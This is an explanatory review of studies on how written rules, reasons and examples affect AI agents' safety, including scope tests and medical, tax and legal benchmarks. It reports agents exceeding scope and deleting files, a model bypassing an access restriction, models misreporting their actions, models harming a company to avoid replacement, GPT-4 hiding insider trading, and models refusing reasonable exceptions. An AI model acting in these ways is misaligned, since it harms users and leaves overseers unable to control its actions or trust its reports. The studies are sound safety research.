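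Agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs, depending on the combination. They crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The next table covers only those runs and compares the two ends of each scale.

| What varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from exact name to vaguest phrase | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
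| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage, from contained to widespread | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Naming the exact target made the largest difference. When a vague request could apply to only one object, an agent can often work out what it means. When several objects fit, the agent may be unable to tell which one the user meant, and the agents in this study usually guessed. A few words that identify the target can therefore prevent more harm than a long description of the task. But even when the instruction named the target exactly, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. That figure includes instructions that were vague about the action.

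Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was widespread (64.0% of runs) as when it was contained (65.5%). Telling an agent that a system is live may therefore do little to make it more careful, although the study compared only two levels of damage.

The kind of system the agents worked on mattered much more. Agents exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on tasks that controlled how software was deployed and how traffic reached it, and in 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring. In the other seven areas, the rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% only as a sign of a trend because it comes from few tasks.

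Some changes can affect more than their direct target. Deleting one branch affects only that branch, but changing a shared traffic rule can affect every service that uses it. If a list of permitted targets includes the shared rule, the agent can disrupt services that the list doesn't mention, so the operator also has to specify which changes to the rule are allowed.

An agent that isn't sure of the target can ask, but Codex-5.1-mini did not commit fewer violations under the harness where it asked more often. It asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs under the Codex harness and 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after analysing the task or planning a change. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier, perhaps by giving the model a specific tool for it. The model crossed a boundary in 32.6% of all runs under Codex and 32.2% under OpenCode, and it had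 fewer safe successes under Codex.

A test that counted only completed tasks would have hidden much of this. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success, at 36.8% of all runs, but it also crossed boundaries most often, in 46.3%. It acted more than the other models and almost never asked.

The study used simplified systems and accepted only one action as correct for each task, so some violations may have been defensible. It also included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and more capable models may guess less often.

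### When an error can't be undone

*Reversibility* is how fully an operator can undo an error, and at what cost. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 risky actions a year and follows its instructions in 99.9% of them, which leaves ten violations. These would cost $500 in total if each took $50 to undo, but $2 million if each destroyed data worth $200,000. Raising compliance to 99.99% would save $450 in the first case and $1.8 million in the second.

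Most domains include both kinds of error. If f is the compliance rate, u is the share of violations that nobody can undo, L is the loss from one of those and R is the cost of repairing any other, the expected loss per action is

(1 − f)·[u·L + (1 − u)·R]

When L is much larger than R, halving u reduces the loss about as much as halving the number of violations. Unlike most of the other features that matter here, reversibility is often something the operator can improve directly, for instance by keeping backups that the agent can't reach. Added instructions are more valuable where errors are permanent, but even slightly imperfect compliance may be unacceptable in those cases.

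*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports in which agents damaged or leaked files, or could have. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 40% of those that made clear whether recovery was possible involved a loss that nobody could fully recover. In 68% of those that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

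Of the 290 reports, the model was a cause in 168, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports had more than one cause. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but went beyond its scope. In one of these, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

In 56 reports, the model did not follow an instruction. It ignored an instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the harness had cut the instruction from the text available to the model while shortening a long session. Some reports involved both problems. Clearer wording or a better model cannot fix the second problem, because the model no longer receives the instruction.

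Strict limits also caused harm when they led people to switch them off. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission list that blocks too much ordinary work can therefore leave an operator with no protection.

The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to publish dramatic failures and nobody counted the sessions that went well. An AI agent labelled the reports, although the researchers reviewed its work. The reports are better evidence of how failures happen than of how common each kind is.

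Zhong and colleagues propose making more errors reversible. They built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes remained on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

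Undoing a change doesn't help when the harm comes from someone seeing information. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files, but lets it make most changes freely and leaves review until the end. An operator could similarly let a refund agent draft replies and prepare refunds by itself, but require approval before it sends a customer's data to another company.

### When the limit is clear but the agent crosses it

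The experiments with instruction files described earlier mostly measured whether agents finished their tasks. Dhuri also tested whether the rules file kept agents within limits. Three of the four agents faced situations that encouraged them to use a forbidden route to a service, take a destructive shortcut, follow an instruction planted in their material or install an invented software package. In the first three types of situation, a program between the agent and a simulated service blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

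Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All of these attempts came from one agent, OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the blocking program stopped them all. The runs were too few to show whether the file made a difference. An error in Dhuri's script put every run in this comparison behind the blocking program, so the study also can't show what the agents would have done without it.

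One result suggests the file may have helped. Without the file, OpenCode found and used an access token it hadn't been given for the task in all five runs. With a file that prohibited this, it tried to do so in one run of five, and the blocking program stopped it. Five runs are too few to settle whether the file helped. Dhuri also notes that the blocking program worked because someone could list the forbidden requests in advance.

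OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took a forbidden action despite a clear instruction and a technical limit. OpenAI told the model, which was designed for long tasks, to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post to GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's, and bypassed a restriction on outside access to post there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

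The conflicting instructions may have contributed, and stating which took priority might have helped. But "only to Slack" was already a permission list with one item, and the restriction gave the model a second reason to stop. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and reports that training them to remember helped them follow instructions for longer.

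Lists have another weakness in long tasks. OpenAI observed that every action can look acceptable by itself while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, much like when the airline agents upgraded a ticket in order to change it. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI made these assessments of its own system.

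In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own testing, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this persistence against staying within scope. A more capable model may therefore need fewer instructions about how to do the work but stronger limits on where it can act.

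Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest why a written permission list may not be enough. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In some runs, the model attacked simulated targets that weren't on its list, even though its instructions said that anything unlisted was out of scope. It sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, in some cases because nothing had explicitly forbidden it.

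The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The results also include no comparison with instructions that lacked the scope statement, so they can't show how much it helped. They still weaken Anthropic's suggestion that listing the systems in scope would probably have kept its models offline. An operator still needs to write the list to tell the agent where it may work, but software should also block the targets that aren't on it.

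## Rules, reasons and examples as kinds of detail

An operator can add other kinds of text besides a list of permitted targets. The operator of the refund agent could extend its policy in at least four ways.

| Kind of detail | Example | Main effect on the accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ask for a photo of any damaged item | Raises coverage |
| Exception | The 30-day limit doesn't apply to faulty goods | Raises rule correctness |
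| Reason | The 30-day limit is there to stop people using goods and then returning them | Improves default judgment where the text is silent |
| Example | A customer reports on day 35 that a new kettle leaks, and the agent refunds it | Raises compliance by showing how to apply a rule |

These effects can overlap. A reason can also help an agent interpret an unclear rule, and an example can work as a rule for similar cases.

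### Anthropic's case for judgment and OpenAI's case for rules

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes guiding a model either by giving it clear rules or by developing judgment and values that it can apply in context. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, though it accepts that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. It compares Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist, and believes judgment combined with a few well-understood rules carries over to new situations better than unexplained constraints do. Ideally, Claude would understand a situation well enough to write the rules itself.

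Anthropic thinks firm rules make the most sense under three conditions:

- Errors are so costly that predictable behaviour, which people can evaluate, becomes critical.
- Individual judgment may not be robust enough.
- Without firm commitments, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

It therefore sets a few absolute limits, such as never giving serious help with a biological weapons attack, and tries to explain those too.

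OpenAI argues for explicit rules that the public can read and the company can revise. Besides hard prohibitions, it sets defaults that operators and users can override. It agrees that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success can be tested objectively, as in mathematics, but says that intelligence alone can't settle how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would set every boundary itself. OpenAI also argues that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as models become more capable and autonomous.

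OpenAI also uses examples, usually a good and a bad answer to the same difficult request. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI keeps only the most informative examples. It doesn't expect rules to capture everything that matters, such as communicating uncertainty well.

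Anthropic and OpenAI both combine firm limits with room for judgment, so they are closer than this contrast suggests. They differ partly because Anthropic writes mainly for Claude, while OpenAI writes mainly for people, who need to be able to tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake. A refund policy is read by both the AI system and people.

### When a firm rule is worth having

Anthropic's three conditions correspond to features of the domain.

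| Anthropic's condition | Feature of the domain | Firm rule for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are very costly | Nobody can undo them, or news of them arrives too late | Never delete a customer's records |
| Judgment may not be robust | Default judgment often causes harm | Use the delivery date in the order record |
| Manipulation would pay | Adaptive adversaries are common | Pay nothing until the warehouse has the item |

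Even where these conditions make a firm rule useful, it may not be possible to write a correct one. That depends on whether the writer can list the situations, whether the environment is stable and whether someone can check the outcomes. In the earlier refund example, following a rule causes less harm than default judgment only if the rule is right more than about 71% of the time. Making every harm ten times as severe would not change that threshold, because the harm from wrong rules and the harm from bad judgment would grow by the same factor. High stakes make it more important to find out whether the rule or default judgment is better, and a firm rule can help with that because its violations are easier to identify.

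OpenAI's remark about mathematics complicates the earlier argument for detailed instructions in domains where outcomes can be checked, because reliable checks also help a company train a model that needs fewer rules. Detailed instructions are then most useful for stating the operator's own choices, such as the length of the return window.

### When the policy leaves out an exception

If a model applies rules strictly, someone has to write the exceptions. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 models and 303 people the same ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a request that broke it to varying degrees. In one, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, but the customer's shirt arrived torn. About 73% of the people would have processed the return, but the models usually refused. In another, a friend asks for flour costing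 no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. About 92% of the people would have bought it, but the models mostly wouldn't.

Asking the models to apply an ethical theory made little difference. GPT-4o produced the argument that spending the extra cent would disrespect the friend's wishes. Training helped more. The next table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rate and the human rate.

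| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with their explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explained answers per scenario than from 303 plain ones, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of scenarios. Gemini did somewhat better with plain answers, so explanations aren't always the better kind of detail. Some of the improvement carried over to scenarios outside the training, where the gap after training on explanations was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini.

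These models date from 2025 or earlier, and agreeing with members of the public isn't the same as being safe. DiSorbo and colleagues note that strictness may be better where an exception could have serious legal consequences. They also didn't test whether stating the policy's purpose in the prompt would have helped. Written exceptions are the simplest fix for an agent this strict, but dishonest customers can falsely claim to qualify for them. Exceptions are safest where the shop can check the condition, for instance by inspecting the torn shirt.

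### Explanations compared with more rules

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between kinds of detail. The researchers trained models on artificial documents that discussed a specification and the reasons behind it. They did this during *midtraining*, a stage between a model's general training on text and its later training on examples of good behaviour (*fine-tuning*).

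A model can generalize differently from the same examples depending on the explanations it saw earlier in training. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small model on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. During midtraining, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

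A more realistic test placed a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that the company might replace it and that it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Its fine-tuning had included only short conversations without tools. The researchers wrote a specification explaining, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Midtraining on it, followed by fine-tuning, lowered the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more data, fine-tuning alone did nearly as well on Qwen3-32B as the combined method.

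Li and colleagues then compared three specifications that shared the same five rules, using the same amount of training for each. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added enough subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Adding either explanations or subrules lowered the rate of harmful behaviour.

They also reduced *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to excuse a harmful action. Training on the five rules alone had introduced this kind of reasoning.

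| Model | Five rules only | With subrules | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specifications were the same length, so length can't explain why explanations did better than subrules. But the comparison used only one set of each, and a better list of subrules might have narrowed the gap. The results give some support to OpenAI's approach, because more explicit rules helped too.

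### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* that midtraining carried over less reliably. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign voyages to ships' crews under a charter. Seven of the charter's rules can decide which crew gets a voyage. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five.

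The models learned those five almost perfectly, even without the charter documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. So when fine-tuning hadn't demonstrated a rule, both models still broke it in about half of cases or more, even after receiving extensive text about it.

Worked examples in the documents accounted for part of the gain. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with descriptions of the same length, compliance rose less. They also removed the worked examples of every rule from the documents for a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and measured how often it chose the crew required by the charter over a cheaper one. Documents with worked examples raised that rate from 22% to 65%, while descriptions alone raised it to 37%.

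Fine-tuning a model on some rules can also reduce its use of others. In a second experiment, the researchers invented a version of Python and fine-tuned models on four of its unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those four rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of four others, which were covered only in midtraining, fell from 75% to 50%.

A few contradictory examples reduced compliance even more. After fine-tuning on examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of cases where a cheaper choice was available. When the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, that rate fell to 13%. Yet the model answered questions about the charter about as well as before, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's explanation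 of a rule to tell whether the model will follow it.

Baines and colleagues also repeated parts of the earlier study. They confirmed that midtraining reduced harmful behaviour in the email test. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 6% with midtraining and 44% with fine-tuning alone. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, these rates rose to 31% and 65%. The cheese result was inconsistent across six models.

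Neither study tested why midtraining worked better in one setting than in the other, but the kind of rule may be part of the reason. Under the charter, a tie between two crews on earlier measures goes to the one with more deferrals that quarter. The documents' main reason for following this convention was that clerks must apply the charter exactly, and nobody could work out the rule from that reason. By contrast, a model that understands why self-preservation can distort judgment has a better basis for deciding what to do in situations the text never mentions.

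Other evidence about what carries over is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a model trained on fictional accounts of AI systems that chose well or badly. The effects mostly faded after further training in reasoning, and in tests less like the stories, but the stories didn't teach a specification. Baines and colleagues report that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that examples explaining why a response is appropriate worked better than examples showing only the right action. This suggests that an operator with room for only a few examples should include the reasons.

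### What a reason is worth in unlisted situations

A reason can help in situations nobody has listed, so it should help most in domains with many such situations. In the two invented domains from the section on listing situations, an agent with 20 provisions and 95% compliance relies on default judgment in about 5% of cases in the concentrated domain and 65% in the long-tailed one. If explaining the policy's purpose lowered the rate of harm in those cases from 5% to 4%, it would prevent about 0.5 harms per 1,000 cases in the concentrated domain and 6.5 in the long-tailed one. Adding another 20 provisions in the long-tailed domain would prevent only about 2.4 per 1,000.

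The one-point improvement is an assumption. The experiments by Li and colleagues make it plausible that reasons help in unlisted situations, but they don't show how much a sentence of explanation in a prompt would help. One of those experiments used 41 million tokens of documents in midtraining. The safety results also come from one family of scenarios, in which a model might do harm to avoid being replaced, and from two mid-sized models much less capable than today's best.

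For conventions, a prompt may need the rules themselves. When Baines and colleagues reminded a trained model of its role, or named the charter and told the model to follow it, its choices hardly changed. Only providing the full list of rules made a significant difference.

None of these experiments included a customer who argued back. An explanation that makes a model less likely to invent an excuse could still help a dishonest customer argue for an exception. If the stated purpose of the 30-day limit is to prevent abuse, someone who has worn a coat for 31 days can claim they bought it in good faith and the limit isn't meant for them. The operator could therefore explain the purpose to guide the agent in unlisted cases, but state that the explanation doesn't allow the agent to waive the limit.

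## Predictions for tasks in medicine, law and finance

Real tasks combine the features described so far, and often some favour more detailed instructions while others count against them. For example, legislators write tax rules out in full and anyone with the right figures can check the result, but the rules change every year and many taxpayers gain by getting round them. An operator has to weigh these features together to predict whether more detail will help.

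### Braithwaite's theory of rules and principles

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite predicted that rules make the law more certain when the conduct they govern is simple and stable and involves little money. He predicted that principles (broad standards) make the law more certain when the conduct is complex, keeps changing and involves large economic interests.

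He argues that when someone complains that a broad provision is unclear, lawmakers split it into two narrower ones. Each is clearer than the original, but together they may overlap or leave a gap, which leads to new disputes and more splitting. This happens faster when large interests are at stake, because companies can pay lawyers to look for gaps. New kinds of transactions also speed it up, since each seems to need its own rule. Eventually every rule is precise, but nobody can predict how the whole set will apply.

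Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw this happen in American nursing-home regulation, where everyone with influence wanted more precise standards. Owners asked for them because homes in similar condition had received different ratings. Consumer groups thought that vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators thought that they gave inspectors too much discretion. A company's prompt could grow in the same way if its legal, fraud and customer service teams each asked for a new rule after every complaint.

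Braithwaite's remedy keeps the rules but ranks them below principles. His companion article, *Making tax law more certain* (2003), proposes that legislators first define a few binding principles, including one against tax avoidance. They would then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions, each with an explanation of how it serves the principles. The rules would work as examples, and a principle would override any rule that conflicted with it. Braithwaite also wanted judges, tax advisers and the public to develop a shared understanding of the principles, because otherwise each reader could apply them differently.

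One objection to principles is that they leave people unsure of where they stand. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, notes the criticism that they let regulators decide after the event that something was wrong. Ford concluded in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* that the crisis showed how risky principles are without an effective regulator to apply them, though she still preferred them to a rush of new rules.

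Complicated rules can also make life simpler. If they stop people from devising convoluted schemes, everyone may spend less on lawyers than under a simple rule that encourages such schemes. A UK government paper reports the common view that rules constrain a regulator's discretion, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw the opposite among American inspectors.

The theory needs two changes before it can apply to AI systems. First, Braithwaite was predicting certainty, which is mostly about whether readers apply a text consistently. Readers can consistently apply a text that is wrong, so predicting harm also requires knowing whether anyone can check the outcomes and how soon they learn of errors. Second, an AI agent that ranks principles above rules may be easier to persuade. A judge hears both sides before setting a rule aside, but an AI agent handling refunds usually hears only from the customer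 who wants the exception.

### Ratings for six tasks

The next table rates two tasks from each field. "High" always means that the feature favours detailed written instructions, so a high rating for evasion means that few people gain by getting round them. The ratings are judgments, and specialists might change several of them.

| Task | Situations can be listed | Readers agree | Stable | Few gain by evasion | Outcomes checkable | Fast, clear feedback | Predicted effect of added detail |
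|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a surgical checklist | High | High | High | High | High | Medium | Large reduction in harm |
| Diagnosing vague symptoms | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low | Little, apart from a short list of danger signs |
| Computing a tax liability | High | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Large reduction, if someone updates the figures |
| Judging reasonable care | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Little, and perhaps more disagreement |
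| Screening a payment | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Moderate reduction that fades as criminals adapt |
| Advising on an investment | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Little on what to buy, more on forbidden conduct |

One bad feature can cancel several good ones, so the predictions don't come from adding up the ratings. Suppose a text covers every case and the agent always follows it, but the text is right only 60% of the time. With the rates of harm from the refund example, following it causes harm in 6.6% of cases, compared with 5% under default judgment. Yet the average of 100%, 100% and 60% is 87%, which makes the text look excellent.

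A task can also contain smaller tasks with different ratings. Doctors can list a few signs that require an urgent test, even though nobody can list everything that might make a patient feel weak. An adviser can write a rule against trading on confidential information, but not one that identifies which shares will do well. The prediction for tasks rated low is therefore that more detailed instructions help only with the parts that can be written down.

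Braithwaite's theory and this table lead to different predictions about tax. Tax law is complex and changing and involves large interests, so he would expect principles to give more certainty than detailed rules. The table predicts a large benefit from detail because the task is to compute what someone owes on facts that are already settled. The theory fits better when a taxpayer is still deciding how to arrange their affairs.

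### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The organisation first tried it in eight hospitals in eight cities, chosen to represent varied economic circumstances, according to *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel*.

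*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell by 47%, from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell by 36%, from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Surgical checklists* (2013) cites these reductions along with a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%.

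Ontario then told its hospitals to use a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before the change with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either change could have been due to chance. A 47% reduction would have lowered the death rate to about 0.38%, which a study this large would easily have detected.

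The prediction therefore succeeded in one study and failed in the other. Surgery in Ontario rates about the same on all six features as surgery in the eight pilot hospitals, so the features can't explain the different results.

Default judgment may explain some of it. In the pilot, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in lower-income countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in higher-income countries, a change small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's surgical teams may already have been doing most of what the checklist asks for. In the earlier accounting, telling people to do what they would have done anyway prevents no harm, however well the task suits written rules.

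How teams used the checklist may also matter. Ontario's hospitals reported using it for nearly all operations, but a completed form doesn't prove that the team stopped to talk. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* found that deaths fell over time after one hospital introduced a checklist for heart operations. It suggests that the benefit comes from better communication and awareness just before surgery, and stresses that teams have to complete the list properly. The study used past records and wasn't randomised, so other improvements at the hospital could also explain the fall.

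Neither the pilot nor the Ontario study randomised its patients, so the true effect could lie between the two results. The pilot hospitals had volunteered and knew that researchers were collecting their results, which alone could have improved care. Surgical checklists are meant to help people who forget things under pressure, but an AI agent's errors may have other causes.

### Medical text in a model's prompt

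In *Optimization of Hepatological Clinical Guidelines Interpretation by Large Language Models*, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo questions about treating hepatitis C whose answers are in a published guideline. The model answered 43% correctly by itself and 99% with the guideline and a tailored prompt. Pasting in the guideline produced only part of this gain. The rest came from converting its tables into text, giving it a consistent structure and telling the model how to use it.

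This supports the prediction for tasks where someone can list the situations in advance. But the researchers wrote the questions to have answers in the guideline, so it covered close to 100% of them. A patient with hepatitis C and three other illnesses might have raised questions the guideline doesn't cover.

A test with less orderly cases went against the prediction. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (*Multi-Model Assurance Analysis*, 2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that doesn't exist. They counted how often six models accepted the detail and elaborated on it. The average rate was 66% without any warning and 44% with an instruction to use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty. For GPT-4o, the most reliable of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

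This short, general instruction produced a substantial gain in work that the table rates as poorly suited to added text. It set a standard aimed at one kind of error, without listing any situations, and the models could apply that standard to details its writers had never seen. The table's prediction fits this result better if "detail" means longer lists of rules than if it means any added text.

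The study measured whether models repeated false information, not whether they reached the right diagnosis. A model that became too suspicious might doubt real but unfamiliar tests, which would be a new source of harm. The models also date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may notice more of the false information without a warning.

### Tax returns, luggage fees and basketball trades

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on three sets of real rules: ten from American Airlines' policy on luggage fees, 54 from the agreements that govern player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA), and 31 from US income tax. The models had to solve 816 problems at three levels of difficulty, and received all the rules for each problem's domain, up to about 20,000 tokens.

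For luggage and tax, a program generated the cases and calculated the answers. People who knew the NBA's rules wrote the basketball problems, each containing a proposal for one or more transactions. The model had to accept the proposal or identify the team and transaction that broke a rule. More bags, more teams and players, or more tax forms made a problem harder.

Tax work suits detailed written instructions in most respects, but these models did very badly at it. On the easiest problems, Llama 3.1 70B used 99% of the relevant rules and performed 83% of the steps correctly, yet only 1% of its final answers were right. On the hardest, it used 85% of the relevant rules and got 75% of the steps right, but none of its final answers were. Xiao and Cai found errors in the tax answers, but these affected 27 of 300 problems, so correcting them would not change this pattern much.

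The scores are low because the tasks take many steps. If a tax return takes 20 calculations and a model has an independent 83% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole return right less than 3% of the time. More text about tax law would not have helped much, because the model already had the right rules and mostly chose the ones that applied. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when external tools did the arithmetic and logic.

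The table's prediction for tax therefore failed for these models. It left out how many provisions have to work together in one case, which is a feature of the domain, just as stability is, and affects the compliance rate. An error on the second line of a tax return usually makes the last line wrong too, whereas a surgical team can get one item on a 19-item checklist wrong without spoiling the other 18.

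The study also tested added detail directly by giving the models one worked example, always of an easy problem. The next table shows scores averaged across the six models.

| Problems | Accuracy without example | Accuracy with example | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage, easy | 10.8% | 32.0% | 6 of 6 |
| Luggage, medium | 7.5% | 22.3% | 6 of 6 |
| Luggage, hard | 3.8% | 11.3% | 6 of 6 |
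| Basketball, easy | 42.5% | 52.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Basketball, medium | 37.0% | 34.0% | 2 of 6 |
| Basketball, hard | 26.0% | 19.8% | 1 of 6 |

The luggage example helped at every level because every luggage problem follows the same procedure. It mainly helped the models identify which rules to use. On the easy problems, they applied 88% of the relevant rules, up from 66%. Of the rules they applied, they applied 90% correctly, up from 84%.

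Basketball trades vary more, and a single easy example can't show how the rules interact when several teams exchange players. On the hard problems, the models used more of the relevant rules after seeing the example (39%, up from 31%), but their answers got worse. The example may have biased them toward simple answers, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. There were only 46 hard basketball problems, so the average fall of six percentage points is about three problems.

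These results fit the prediction that detail helps more where cases resemble each other. They also fit Braithwaite's theory, because teams have a lot of money at stake in player contracts, and Zhou and colleagues found that models confused similar rules. But the study didn't test a version of the basketball rules written as principles, so it can't show that principles would have worked better. Every model also had the full rules throughout, so the study measures the value of an example but not of the rules.

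### Judging the quality of care

Courts ask whether a doctor or driver took reasonable care. Nursing-home inspectors make a similar judgment, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe a Wisconsin project that tested a short list of criteria for it. In the first stage, five pairs of professionals visited nine homes and scored them on 11 criteria. Their scores agreed fairly well, with an average reliability of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores also had a correlation of 0.76 with separate overall ratings of each home's care from 0 to 100.

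The short list of 11 criteria produced consistent judgments about care, but these had little relation to the violations that government inspectors cited under the full regulations. In a later sample of 65 homes, the correlation between the 11-criterion score and the number of violations cited was only 0.12.

That supports half of the prediction for judging reasonable care. The table predicted little benefit from either more rules or a little structure. More rules seem not to have helped, but a little structure did. The best amount of detail for this kind of judgment may be closer to 11 criteria than to one broad standard or a thousand rules.

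In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements between inspectors arose because they had collected different information, and the other half because they interpreted a standard differently. Text that defines "reasonable" more precisely can reduce only the second kind. An operator that uses a model to assess accident claims might gain as much by listing the records the model has to read before deciding.

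These results concern people, and the inspectors in each comparison had similar training. Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would agree less, even under the same 31 standards. An operator who moves a broad standard from one company's model to another's could likewise find that the two models apply it differently.

### Simulated insider trading

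*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early finance experiment that varied the instructions given to a model that could profit from breaking the law. GPT-4 managed a simulated investment portfolio for a struggling company that needed better results. A trader told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, but it usually bought the shares anyway and hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

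The researchers added instructions that discouraged illegal conduct, some more firmly than others. Strongly worded instructions that named insider trading made such trades much rarer, but a few still occurred under some versions.

This fits the prediction that detail helps with forbidden conduct even when it can't help with choosing investments. Someone writing a ban on trading on confidential information can describe the forbidden situation in advance, without forecasting the market. But GPT-4's false explanation shows why the outcome is hard to check. A manager who saw only the trade and the report would have found the investment decision plausible. To detect the violation, the manager would have needed a record of the messages the agent had received.

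The experiment used one scenario and a model that is now more than three years old, so its rates don't apply to current systems. The scenario put the agent under pressure, but no outsider tried to persuade it.

The closest evidence on payment screening is Pai and Xian's earlier banking test, in which identity checks offered little protection against money mules. This matches the prediction that rules help less where criminals can satisfy them without lying. The test did not compare policies of different lengths, so it can't show how much a more detailed policy would have helped or how soon its benefit would fade.

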